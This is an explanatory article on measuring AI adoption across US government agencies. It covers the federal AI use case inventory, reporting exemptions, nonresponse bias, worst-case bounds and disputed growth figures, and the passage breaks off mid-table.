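# Measuring AI Use in Government When Many Agencies Do Not Answer

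## What counts as AI adoption in government, and who is asked to report it

AI adoption in government is the extent to which public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work, from picking tax returns for audit to drafting memos with a chatbot. Governments try to measure it by ordering agencies to list their AI, surveying officials, auditing records and looking for indirect traces. In the United States, the main instrument is the federal AI use case inventory, a yearly list that civilian agencies must file with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which carries out the president's policies for managing the executive branch. An AI use case is one application of AI to a particular agency purpose. OMB's government-wide file, the consolidated inventory, listed 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*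 (2026).

That number counts list entries, not the share of agencies that have AI or the share of officials who use it. An agency that filed no entries is left out of the count, however much AI it runs.

### Five meanings of adoption

People use the word "adoption" for at least five things: whether an agency has any AI system, how many systems it has, what share of its staff use AI, how often they use it, and how far the agency's decisions depend on it. An agency can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

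A hypothetical harbor permit office has 1,000 employees and three AI systems. Everyone has a license for the first, a chat assistant, and 600 people open it in a typical month. Most of them open it once or twice, while 100 use it every working day. Some of the same people use the second system, which transcribes meetings. The third is a model that scores permit applications for signs of fraud. Only 12 clerks see the scores, all of them daily users of the assistant, but they decide 36,000 of the office's 40,000 yearly applications on the score alone. The office then retires the fraud model.

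| Quantity | With the fraud model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Number of AI systems | 3 | 2 |
| Staff who use AI in a given month | 60% | 60% |
| Staff who use AI every working day | 10% | 10% |
| Permit decisions that rest on AI alone | 90% | 0% |

This is a major change for applicants, but a staff survey would not detect it. Conversely, a training drive that increased monthly users from 600 to 900 would raise the share of staff using AI by half without changing the number of systems or the outcome of any application.

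Real agencies show the same split. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources agency. Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*, reported that more than 70 percent of its personnel already use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that the agency has four AI tools. Four sounds like very little and 70 percent sounds like a lot. (Four tools can also serve many more than four purposes, so even the small number is not yet a count of use cases.)

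Each quantity has a weakness. Whether an agency has any AI stops being informative once every agency has bought office software with a built-in assistant. The number of use cases overstates the number of running systems because it includes systems that are planned or still in development. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 126 active use cases at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as of June 2025. The IRS listed 77 of them, or 61 percent, as still in development. An earlier GAO audit found a similar pattern across agencies for fiscal year 2022. Most reported use cases were in the planning phase, and agencies reported current use in only about 200 instances.

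Most citizens would probably want to know how far government decisions depend on AI, but this is the hardest aspect of adoption to measure. The nearest federal proxy is the label "high-impact AI". OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The use still counts as high-impact if an official reviews each output. Agencies apply the label to their own entries, and it is only a yes or a no, so a model used to decide ten cases a year gets the same label as one used to decide a million.

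OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets out 23 fields that may apply to a federal AI use case, plus nine on risk management for use cases that are both deployed and high-impact. None of these 32 fields covers how many employees use the AI or how often, so measuring staff use requires surveys or usage records. The US inventory can show which agencies report AI, how many use cases they report and, if interpreted with care, where AI influences decisions.

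### How measurements go wrong

Survey statisticians have a vocabulary for missing and mistaken answers, and most of it carries over to inventories.

A measurement starts from a *frame*, the list of agencies, systems or people that it should cover. *Coverage error* arises when the frame leaves out part of the population of interest, so whether an omission is an error depends on which population one wants to measure. The Defense Department does not file an inventory, for example, which leaves a gap of unknown size in any figure for the whole US government but does not affect a study of civilian agencies. An agency that does file an inventory can also leave systems out of it. IRS officials told GAO about several AI-enabled tools, under contract to help build criminal cases, that were missing from the inventory the IRS had filed.

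*Unit nonresponse* means that an agency or person received a request and returned nothing. *Item nonresponse* means that a return arrived with a required question blank. GAO found, for example, that more than a quarter of the IRS entries had no information on how the use case would benefit the agency. A *nil return* is an explicit statement that an agency has no AI use cases. Without nil returns, an analyst can't distinguish agencies that have no AI from agencies that ignored the request, and entering a zero for every agency that didn't respond amounts to making up data.

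*Self-selection* occurs when taking part depends on something related to the answer. Suppose the permit office emails its staff a questionnaire about AI, and 80 of the 100 daily users reply but only 200 of the other 900 employees do. Daily users then make up 29 percent of the replies, though they are only 10 percent of the staff. Among agencies, the bias may run the other way, because an agency with an embarrassing system has a reason not to reply. The returns would then understate the use that matters.

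*Measurement error* occurs when an agency gives a wrong answer. The IRS, for example, deleted some entries from its inventory after finding that the systems did not involve AI. Including such systems inflates the count and forgetting others lowers it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### How the US inventory works

President Trump created the inventory in his first term, with Executive Order 13960 of December 3, 2020. The order gave the council of federal chief information officers 60 days to settle the format (Federal Register, 2020). Agencies then had 180 days to list their "non-classified and non-sensitive" use cases, current and planned. They had to repeat this every year and publish the results as far as the law allowed. They also had to check each AI application against the order's principles, and fix or retire any that failed. The inventory was thus designed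 for compliance rather than as a statistical series, which helps explain how it later performed as one.

Congress put the duty into law two years later. The Advancing American AI Act, enacted on December 23, 2022, directs OMB's director to require an inventory from each agency, starting within 60 days and continuing for five years. That period ends around February 2028. Unless Congress extends it, the inventory will then be required mainly by the executive order and OMB policy, both of which a president can withdraw. The AI in Government Act of 2020 separately requires each agency to periodically publish either a plan for complying with OMB's AI guidance or a written determination that it does not use AI and does not expect to.

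OMB has turned these laws into instructions under two presidents. It issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, under President Biden in March 2024, and replaced it with M-25-21 under President Trump in April 2025. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) found the continuity between the two more striking than the differences. Friedler contributed to the Biden memorandum and so has some stake in its survival, but the texts support the finding as far as the inventory is concerned. Both require agencies to compile an inventory at least once a year, submit it to OMB and post a public version on their websites. The 2025 memorandum merges two earlier labels, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting", into "high-impact".

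Each agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for promoting AI adoption, maintains its inventory. In the 2025 round, agencies had until December 22, 2025 to submit their inventories to OMB and until January 28, 2026 to post a machine-readable public version. The public deadline was originally December 2, but the administration moved it because of a 43-day government shutdown, the news outlet FedScoop reported. Parts of a department file through the parent department, so the Treasury's inventory includes the IRS's entries. OMB then publishes the consolidated inventory on GitHub, a code-sharing website.

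Agencies had to report use cases at every stage, from acquisition or development through pilot to deployment, and keep retired ones on the list for another year. When in doubt about a use case, they were to include it. For 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as summarizing a report or transcribing a meeting, OMB accepted a collective report in place of individual entries. The permit office could have reported its assistant and transcription tool this way and listed only the fraud model individually.

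OMB also requires an agency without AI to say so in an email to OMB and a notice on its website. In theory, a missing response should never be ambiguous, because every agency covered by the rules must provide either a list or a statement that it has nothing to list.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name*. It should not by itself change what agencies must report, but it may well complicate keyword searches.

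### Who does not have to report

The Defense Department and the intelligence community (the spy agencies and the intelligence branches of other departments) do not file inventories. Executive Order 13960 excluded both. Congress exempted Defense in the inventory section of the 2022 act, and OMB has kept both exemptions in each memorandum.

The 2020 order left out independent regulators, such as the Federal Reserve Board, but they are now covered. The 2022 act defines "agency" more broadly, and OMB confirmed in a footnote to M-25-21 that this definition includes them. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* accordingly offers one file of individual use cases for 2025 and another of common commercial ones, which OMB also calls "consolidated". The same footnote excludes GAO, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned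 facilities that contractors operate, including national defense laboratories.

Other exemptions depend on the AI itself, no matter who runs it. Agencies do not report AI that is part of a national security system. They also do not report AI in basic or applied research, unless the research is aimed at a particular agency application, the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has an approved agreement to put it into operation.

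Agencies may also report a use case to OMB but withhold it from the public, on grounds such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. OMB told agencies not to withhold a use case to avoid embarrassment or because the public never deals with the system. Exemptions and withholding together can keep a large share of use cases out of public inventories. In 2024, by GAO's count, the IRS had 107 use cases on its internal inventory and 49 on its public one.

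M-24-10 partly remedied this by requiring agencies to publish yearly aggregate figures on use cases they did not list individually. OMB gave the Defense Department's use cases as an example. The public would have known how many use cases were unlisted and how many of those affected rights or safety. M-25-21 has no such requirement. The 2025 instructions keep only a small part of it, requiring agencies to publish the number of withheld use cases for which they have waived a risk safeguard.

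### Who relies on the figures

OMB uses the inventory to enforce safeguards for high-impact AI. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place, including testing before deployment and a way for affected people to appeal, and they must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Because the inventory is one of the ways OMB can check compliance, a use case that is missing or mislabeled may escape the safeguards as well as the count. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, also examine these labels. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general called on the agency to classify its high-impact uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

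Members of Congress rely on the inventories mostly through GAO, which audited the IRS at the request of two House members. When Congress wrote the 2022 act, it also meant the inventories for agencies looking for uses they have in common, the public, and companies that want to sell to the government. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) argues that guidance on inventories and similar documentation plays an outsized role in public trust in government AI.

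Journalists and researchers use the totals to measure growth, the purpose the inventory suits least. GovExec took the 2025 total, more than double the previous year's, as a sign of the government's "continued appetite" for advanced AI. That may be right, since the IRS audit also found that most of that agency's use cases had begun within the previous three years. But FedScoop, which calls the inventories a "barometer" of adoption, cautions that agencies have been confused about what to include and that some year-to-year changes reflect only better reporting.

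## How missing answers distort an adoption figure

Suppose a government asks its 200 agencies whether they use AI. Eighty answer and 60 of those say yes, so the government announces that 75 percent of agencies use AI. An auditor then visits the 120 agencies that didn't answer and finds AI in 30 of them, or a quarter. In total, 90 of the 200 agencies use AI, so the true share is 45 percent. The announced figure was 30 percentage points too high, even though every answer was truthful and the arithmetic was right.

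Normally nobody makes those 120 visits, so anyone who reads the announcement has to judge how far off it could be.

### The size of the bias

The true share is a weighted average of two groups, the agencies that answered and the agencies that didn't:

true share = response rate × respondents' share + (1 − response rate) × nonrespondents' share

Subtracting this from the respondents' share gives the bias, meaning the amount by which the reported figure is too high:

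bias = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' share − nonrespondents' share)

In the example, that is 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. The same formula holds for any average, such as the number of AI systems per agency, if "mean" replaces "share".

The bias is a product, so it stays small when either factor is small. Groves and Couper illustrate this in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse* with a survey of clothing expenses in which respondents spent an average of $201 in a quarter. If 95 percent of people respond and the rest spent an average of $501, the survey understates average spending by only $15. If 60 percent respond and the rest averaged $228, the error is $10.80. But if 60 percent respond and the rest averaged $501, the survey is $120 too low, more than a third of the true average.

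A survey's organizers can calculate the response rate, but they usually don't know how nonrespondents differ from respondents because the nonrespondents didn't provide that information.

### Why a low response rate does not prove bias

The formula above sorts agencies into those that answer and those that don't, as if this were a fixed trait. In practice, an agency that ignored a request in March might have answered it in May. Statisticians therefore often give each agency a *response propensity*, the probability that it answers. The average among respondents is then, approximately, an average in which each agency counts in proportion to its propensity. Subtracting the true average gives a second form of the bias:

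bias ≈ covariance of response propensity and outcome ÷ mean response propensity

The covariance is the average product of the two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive if agencies that use AI are more likely to answer than agencies that do not, negative if they are less likely, and zero if both groups are equally likely.

For each of the 200 agencies, the outcome is 1 if it has AI and 0 if it doesn't. Of the 90 adopters, 60 answered, so their response propensity is about 0.67. Of the 110 others, 20 answered, so theirs is about 0.18. The average product of propensity and outcome is 0.30, and the product of their averages is 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so the covariance is 0.12. Dividing it by the mean propensity of 0.40 gives a bias of 0.30, which is the difference between the adoption rate among respondents (0.75) and the rate among all agencies (0.45).

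The response rate can be a misleading guide to bias. If the government doubled the length of its questionnaire and every agency became half as likely to answer, 40 agencies would answer and 30 would say yes. The response rate would fall from 40 to 20 percent, but the reported share would still be 75 percent and the bias 30 points. The bias arises because adopters are 3.7 times as likely to answer as other agencies. If the two groups were equally likely to answer, there would be no bias at any response rate, though a handful of replies could still be unrepresentative by chance.

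A higher response rate can make the adoption figure less accurate. If reminders to the original 120 agencies that did not answer bring in 20 more replies, all from adopters, the response rate rises to 50 percent and the reported share rises to 80 percent, which is further from the true share.

In real surveys, response rates and bias are also only loosely related. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies in which Groves and Peytcheva found very little correlation between the two. In one comparison, a five-day poll with a 25 percent response rate matched a longer, more rigorous poll with a 50 percent rate, within statistical error, on 77 of 84 results. But a Belgian health survey with a 61 percent response rate produced an estimate of poor health 19 percent lower than that of the census, which nearly everyone had answered.

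Response rates still matter. Brick and Tourangeau (2017), in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, reexamined the Groves and Peytcheva data and found important variation in bias between studies, as well as among estimates within a study. They argue that raising response rates can reduce bias on average. A high response rate also limits the possible error. If 95 percent of agencies answer, missing answers can't throw the reported share off by more than five percentage points, however different the other agencies are.

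A low response rate is best treated as a warning that the adoption figure may be biased. According to the National Research Council, OMB's standards for federally sponsored surveys require agencies to analyze possible nonresponse bias if they expect fewer than 80 percent of those asked to respond, or fewer than 70 percent to answer a particular question.

Such an analysis can compare respondents with nonrespondents on facts already known about both. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints to rate research hypotheses that AI had generated from their papers. Only 6,749 took part, but the team found no evidence that they differed systematically from nonparticipants on any observed characteristic, and their spread across 117 research subtopics closely matched that of the papers. The check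 can't rule out differences the team did not observe, such as how nonparticipants would have rated the hypotheses. A government could run the same kind of check on its agencies, since it knows their budgets, staff numbers and missions whether or not they answer.

A more direct test is to question some of the nonrespondents. Detecting a large bias this way takes only a few of them. Groves and Couper calculate that a follow-up with seven nonrespondents would be enough to detect the bias in the worst of their clothing examples. The mildest example would require 20,408, but the bias there is only $1.35, which hardly justifies the effort.

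### What the answers establish on their own

If nobody can question the silent agencies, the only safe approach is to consider every possibility. If none of the 120 uses AI, the true share is 60 out of 200, or 30 percent. If all of them do, it is 180 out of 200, or 90 percent. Without assumptions about the silent agencies, the true share could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent.

Economists call these *worst-case bounds*, and Charles Manski has developed them since the late 1980s. For a yes-or-no question, the distance between the bounds equals the nonresponse rate, here 60 points. To narrow the range to 10 points, the government would need answers from 90 percent of its agencies.

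Surveying more agencies doesn't narrow the range if the response rate stays the same. With 800 replies from 2,000 agencies, and the same 75 percent saying yes, the range would again be 30 to 90 percent. The usual "margin of error" doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers only chance variation in a random sample. For 80 replies, it would be a little under 10 points either way. A report could therefore give a seemingly cautious range of roughly 65 to 85 percent that still misses the true figure by 20 points.

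*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies the bounds to a presidential election poll from the summer of 2024, in which about 1.4 percent of the voters who were called responded. The conventional method gave Donald Trump 54.4 percent of the two-party vote, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about the people who did not respond, the result was 50.1 percent, plus or minus 49.3 points, so the poll alone established almost nothing about his share of the vote.

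The 50.1 percent is the midpoint of the possible range. Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint to pollsters who must give a single number but know nothing about nonrespondents. For the 200 agencies, the midpoint is 60 percent, which can't be wrong by more than 30 points, whereas the announced 75 percent could be wrong by as much as 45. The midpoint limits the possible error, but there is no particular reason to believe it is the true share.

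Most people would be willing to assume something about the silent agencies, and each assumption narrows the range:

| Assumption about the 120 silent agencies | Possible true share of all 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 30% to 90% |
| They are no likelier to use AI than the agencies that answered | 30% to 75% |
| Between 10% and 50% of them use AI | 36% to 60% |
| Their share is within 10 points of the respondents' share | 69% to 81% |
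| Their share equals the respondents' share | 75% |

The last two rows give the most precise results, and both exclude the true value of 45 percent. Their precision comes entirely from the assumption. Manski explores this trade-off for government statistics in *Credible Interval Estimates for Official Statistics with Survey Nonresponse*. Statisticians in that field usually assume that nonresponse is random once they have accounted for known characteristics.

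The bounds also help test specific claims. The claim that "most agencies use AI" is true only if more than 40 of the 120 agencies that did not answer, or over a third, use it. People who know the agencies can argue about whether that is plausible more easily than they can argue about the 75 percent figure in the abstract.

Even the widest range accounts only for missing answers, so it can still be wrong if any of the 80 agencies answered incorrectly or the list of 200 was incomplete. Agencies that returned the survey but skipped the AI question (item nonresponse) also count as missing, because their answers are just as unknown.

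### Why agencies stay silent

Which assumption is reasonable depends on why agencies didn't answer. In *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, Auerbach (2025) describes three causal patterns from the work of Groves and colleagues.

With *separate causes*, agencies fail to answer for reasons unrelated to whether they use AI. The request may go to an official who has retired, or the filing website may break down on the day of the deadline. Statisticians call these answers "missing completely at random". Apart from chance differences, the silent agencies use AI at the same rate as those that answered, so the share of respondents using AI needs no correction.

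A *common cause* is a third factor that affects both AI use and the chance of answering. Agency size is a likely one. A large department has money for AI and staff to fill in forms, while a commission with 30 employees may have neither. Suppose 60 of the 200 agencies are large, all of them answer, and 55 use AI. Of the 140 small agencies, only 20 answer, and five of those use AI. This gives the same 80 answers and 60 adopters as before. If the small agencies that answered are typical of small agencies, a quarter of all 140, or 35, use AI. Adding the 55 large adopters gives 90 of the 200 agencies, which is the true share of 45 percent.

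That calculation is a simple case of *poststratification*, or reweighting respondents so that known groups count in proportion to their true size. It works when agencies that answer are like agencies of the same size that don't. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", even though the answers are not missing at random overall. The National Research Council describes a US survey on adult education in which women were more likely than men to respond, and weighting by sex solved the problem.

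Under the remaining pattern, which Auerbach calls the *survey variable cause* model, the trait being measured affects whether an agency answers. An agency that is proud of its new chatbot responds to show it off, while an agency without AI sees the word in the subject line and decides that the request is meant for somebody else. Reweighting by size can't fix this, because adopters are also more likely to answer than non-adopters of the same size.

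Volunteering is a well-documented example. Surveys overstate how many people volunteer because volunteers are more likely to respond. According to the National Research Council, this difference persists within demographic groups, so the standard corrections don't remove it. The overstatement has probably grown as response rates have fallen, which could hide a real decline in volunteering.

Attitudes to AI may have a similar effect. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined human participants with AI. Those who said they were likely to join had a more positive average attitude toward AI (3.63) than those who said they were unlikely to (3.13). The study measured stated willingness rather than actual participation, and the panel itself included AI, but a survey of officials about AI could plausibly attract the same kind of person. This is a reason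 for caution about results such as those in *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), where 74 percent of public sector workers had used AI at work. Its authors warn that their online participants may be unusually keen on technology.

The federal government's staff survey shows how much this pattern could matter. About a third of eligible federal employees answered it in 2022, and 31 percent of them were not satisfied with their organization. The standard correction, reweighting by agency, age, sex and other characteristics, raised the figure only to 34 percent. Auerbach instead used the timing of the replies and estimated that dissatisfied employees were roughly twice as likely to respond as others, and that the true figure was about 20 percent. If that estimate is right, reweighting moved the figure in the wrong direction.

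Agencies can also decline to answer because they use AI, and the reported share of agencies using it is then too low. A police agency that uses face recognition, or an immigration agency that uses AI to choose whom to investigate, may expect lawsuits and bad press if it says so. It may also worry that disclosure would help the people it investigates.

This kind of silence is hard to document because an agency that wants to conceal a system is unlikely to explain itself. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards for AI. However, GAO found that the department's January 2026 inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required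 Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that the entries give little detail on how well the enforcement tools perform. Neither source shows that DHS left anything out because it was sensitive, and checking the required fields can't reveal a system that has no entry.

Agencies sometimes withhold answers even from official auditors. GAO spent 18 months auditing how the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative, handled agencies' data. Four agencies gave incomplete information, and the Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not engage with the audit, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). The audit was not about AI, but it suggests that a legal duty to cooperate does not guarantee an answer, and that the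 agencies with the most sensitive information are not necessarily the ones that respond.

An analyst can't tell from the returns alone which pattern is at work. In the earlier example with large and small agencies, five of the 20 small agencies that answered use AI. If the 120 silent ones are similar, the true share of all agencies using AI is 45 percent. If half of those 120 use AI but would rather not discuss it, the true share is 60 percent, and reweighting by size gives an answer that is 15 points too low. The 80 returned forms are identical in both cases, so the analyst can only distinguish them with outside information, such as contracts, audits or a follow-up with some of the silent agencies.

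### Why shares and counts err in opposite directions

The adoption figure discussed so far is a share of the agencies that answered. Leaving an agency out can raise or lower that share, because the agency is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. An inventory usually produces a count instead, and an agency that doesn't answer adds nothing to it, as if it had reported zero.

That is why the same 80 replies overstate the share of agencies with AI (75 percent instead of 45) and understate the number (60 instead of 90). As Groves and Couper point out, a total based only on respondents is always too low for anything that can't be negative, unless the nonrespondents have none of it. A count can be too high because of false or duplicate entries, but not because of missing replies.

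The two errors go in opposite directions only if adopters are more likely than other agencies to answer. If adopters are less likely to answer, both figures are too low. The table compares the original example with one in which 80 agencies again answer but only 24 report using AI, because most of the 90 adopters do not respond.

| Figure | True value | Adopters answer more readily | Adopters keep quiet |
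|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agencies with AI, among those that answered | 45% | 75% | 30% |
| Number of agencies that report AI | 90 | 60 | 24 |
| Share of all 200 agencies, with silence counted as "no" | 45% | 30% | 12% |

The bottom row shows the share an analyst gets by entering a zero for each agency that did not answer. In the original example this is 30 percent, the lowest value that the answers allow. Using the same replies, one newspaper could divide by the 80 agencies that answered and report that 75 percent of agencies use AI, while another could divide by all 200 and report 30 percent.

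Counts of use cases are even harder to correct, because a silent agency can add at most one to the number of agencies with AI but might have any number of use cases. Suppose the 60 agencies that reported AI list ten use cases each, and the 30 silent adopters have five each. The inventory shows 600 use cases, but the true total is 750. An analyst who compensates by scaling up from 80 agencies to 200 gets 1,500, twice the true total, because this method assumes that the silent agencies average as many use cases as those that answered. The uncorrected count is closer in this case, and missing answers can only make it too low.

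Nonresponse can also create false trends. Groves and Couper show that when two groups have different response rates, comparing them can be misleading even if respondents differ from nonrespondents by the same amount in both groups. The same applies to comparing two years. Suppose AI use does not change, but a stern letter raises the number of agencies that answer from 80 to 140. Of the 60 new respondents, 15 use AI, the same proportion as among the agencies that still do not answer. The number of agencies reporting AI use rises from 60 to 75, a 25 percent increase, while the share among respondents falls from 75 to 54 percent. An analyst who looked only at agencies that answered in both years would correctly find no change among them, but would learn nothing about the rest.

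## Agencies and systems missing from the US federal inventory

In 2020, before federal agencies had to list their AI, researchers canvassed 142 of the most significant federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies and found 157 AI use cases at 64 of them (45 percent), according to *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026). The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned the count.

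The true numbers were probably higher, because the team counted only machine learning (systems that learn from data), a narrower category than AI as the later executive order defined it. The results also describe 2019. But the researchers did not wait for agencies to file lists, so their count can serve as a check on the lists that agencies filed later. If an agency had AI in 2019 and published nothing in 2022, the reason is unlikely to be that it had no AI.

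### Who had published nothing by 2022

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) checked whether agencies had posted their inventories, which were due by March 2022. Ho had also worked on the 2020 count. In October and November 2022, the Stanford team took an official directory of 278 executive agencies and removed the military, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies that the 2020 order exempted. They then searched for inventories from the remaining 220, using the recommended web address, a general web search, each agency's own website and the government's AI portal.

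They found nothing for 168 of the 220, or 76 percent. They repeated the calculation for agencies with more than 400 employees, and for agencies where the 2020 count had found AI. They did each calculation twice, once counting sub-agencies separately and once grouping them under their parent departments.

| Agencies considered | No inventory, sub-agencies separate | No inventory, grouped by parent |
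|---|---|---|
| All | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| AI found in the 2020 count | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

About half of the 23 agencies had no inventory, but the paper is inconsistent about the exact number. Its table shows 11 agencies without one, but according to its text, 11 did have one, which would leave 12, or 52 percent, without.

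The 48 percent figure is stronger evidence of a problem than the 76 percent figure. Neither the 2020 order nor the guidance at the time required agencies without AI to report that they had none, so some of the 168 may have had nothing to list. That explanation is much less likely for the 23 large agencies where researchers had already found AI. A few might have dropped their systems since 2019 or had only exempt ones, but this is unlikely to be true of half of them.

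Agencies that reported no AI use cases may still have had some. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) stated that it had no relevant AI use cases, although the 2020 count had found at least one there. Lawrence and colleagues counted HUD as compliant in the first two rows of the table and as noncompliant in the last.

Grouping agencies by parent can hide gaps, because one diligent office makes a whole department look as if it has reported. The Department of Energy's inventory had 45 use cases, all from three offices. Its fossil energy office was not among them, though it had boasted in 2020 of more than 60 AI projects. At the Interior Department, the US Geological Survey supplied 55 of 65 use cases. Offices that did report could also omit systems. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about its facial recognition service for travelers and had published six privacy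 assessments of its entry and exit checks, but the inventory of its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, did not include the service.

In a rough comparison using the same figures, agencies with AI appear to have been more likely to answer. Of the 49 agencies with AI in the 2020 count, 26 had published use cases, or 53 percent. By subtraction, about 15 percent of the other 171 had an inventory. But part of the gap comes from how agencies were counted. A sub-agency counted as reporting if its use cases appeared in its parent's inventory, and a sub-agency without AI has no use cases to list.

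After Lawrence and colleagues released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury, HUD and the Department of Transportation, responded by posting an inventory or an explanation before the paper came out the following August. OMB has special authority over the finances of all but one of the agencies they knew had published late, which suggests to them that pressure from the White House matters.

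### Why 2025 growth was both 105 percent and 69 percent

The consolidated inventory had 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. By these counts, it tripled from 2023 to 2024 and grew by 69 percent from 2024 to 2025.

GovExec and Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) both reported that AI use cases grew 105 percent for 2025. They calculated the growth correctly, but from OMB's first count for 2024, which was 1,757, instead of the updated count of 2,133. The White House released the first count on December 17, 2024. It covered 37 agencies, according to *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (Werner, 2024). FedScoop reported that several agencies had missed the deadline, and OMB's updated file has 376 more entries.

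The 69 percent figure is better because it compares two files that both include late submissions. OMB released the 2025 file in April 2026, more than two months after agencies had to publish their lists. If every agency had refiled the same entries for 2025, comparing the 2025 file with the first 2024 release would still have shown 21 percent growth.

But even the 69 percent increase doesn't measure how much the government's use of AI grew. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* traces much of the increase to NASA, which went from 18 use cases to 425. A NASA spokeswoman said there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use. NASA had started listing research and development work that it previously left out. The Energy Department's list also grew by 330 percent, to 340 use cases. FedScoop gives no cause for that rise, but officials at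 both agencies had told GAO that their totals fell in 2024 because the guidance on reporting research was clarified.

Leaving out these two agencies makes a large difference:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 release | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Updated 2024 file | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Updated file, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Updated file, without NASA and Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

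The bottom row is not the true growth rate either, because Energy may have started some new projects, and other agencies may have changed how they report without telling a journalist. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the inventory for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the growth probably came from both better reporting and new uses, and also from NASA.

Matching individual entries across years would be a better way to find new uses, but the files make this hard. The 2024 file had no column for identification numbers, and 704 entries in the 2025 file had no number. Das and colleagues matched entries by identifier or title where they could, then had software propose pairs with similar names and descriptions for a person to review. The reviewer accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90", which had a similarity score of 0.51 out of 1, as the same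 system. The "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and the "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored nearly as high, at 0.48, but were different systems.

Das and colleagues matched 1,332 entries between the 2024 and 2025 files. In the 2025 file, 2,279 entries, or 63 percent, have no known predecessor, and 801 entries in the 2024 file have no known successor. They do not call the first group new or the second discontinued, because agencies also rename, merge and split use cases, and any matching rule can miss a heavily rewritten entry.

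### What the "56 agencies" and "41 agencies" are

GovExec attributed the 3,611 use cases to 56 "submitting agencies". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 41 agencies for what is clearly the same set of entries, and FedScoop reported roughly 40. The 41 agencies each listed at least one individual use case. The 56 seem to include every agency that submitted anything, though GovExec does not explain what the other 15 submitted.

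Fifteen of the 56 agencies list no individual use cases, probably because they reported only in the separate file on common commercial AI, which was new in 2025. That file covers 45 agencies, according to Das and colleagues. If every agency appears in at least one of the two files, 30 appear in both, 11 listed only individual use cases and 15 reported only commercial AI. This breakdown is inferred from the totals, and some of the 15 may instead have reported that they had nothing to list. The average number of use cases per agency should be calculated over the 41 agencies that listed individual use cases, which gives 88, rather than over all 56, which gives 64.

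Neither number is a response rate, because neither comes with a count of the agencies that had to report. The Stanford study provides a very rough denominator. It counted 78 parent-level agencies in 2022, after excluding 19 independent regulators that the rules now cover. Adding them back gives at most 97, since some of the regulators sit inside larger departments. With 97 as the denominator, about 42 percent of agencies listed an individual use case for 2025 and about 58 percent submitted something. The government has reorganized since 2022, so these percentages could easily be off by several points. They also don't show how many of the remaining agencies have no AI.

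Agencies can also drop out of the inventory. Brookings found that nine of the 41 agencies reported use cases for the first time in 2025, so at most 32 of them had reported before. If Werner's figure of 37 agencies for 2024 counts agencies the same way, at least five of those 37 had no individual entries in 2025. Retired use cases stay on the list for another year, so retirement would not explain the missing entries. The agencies may have closed, failed to file, or had only the kind of commercial AI that agencies could now report in the other file.

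### How much of the growth came from new reporters

More agencies report than before, and this could by itself make AI use seem to grow. Brookings divides agencies by number of employees:

| Size of agency | Agencies reporting, 2023 | Agencies reporting, 2025 | Average use cases, 2024 | Average use cases, 2025 |
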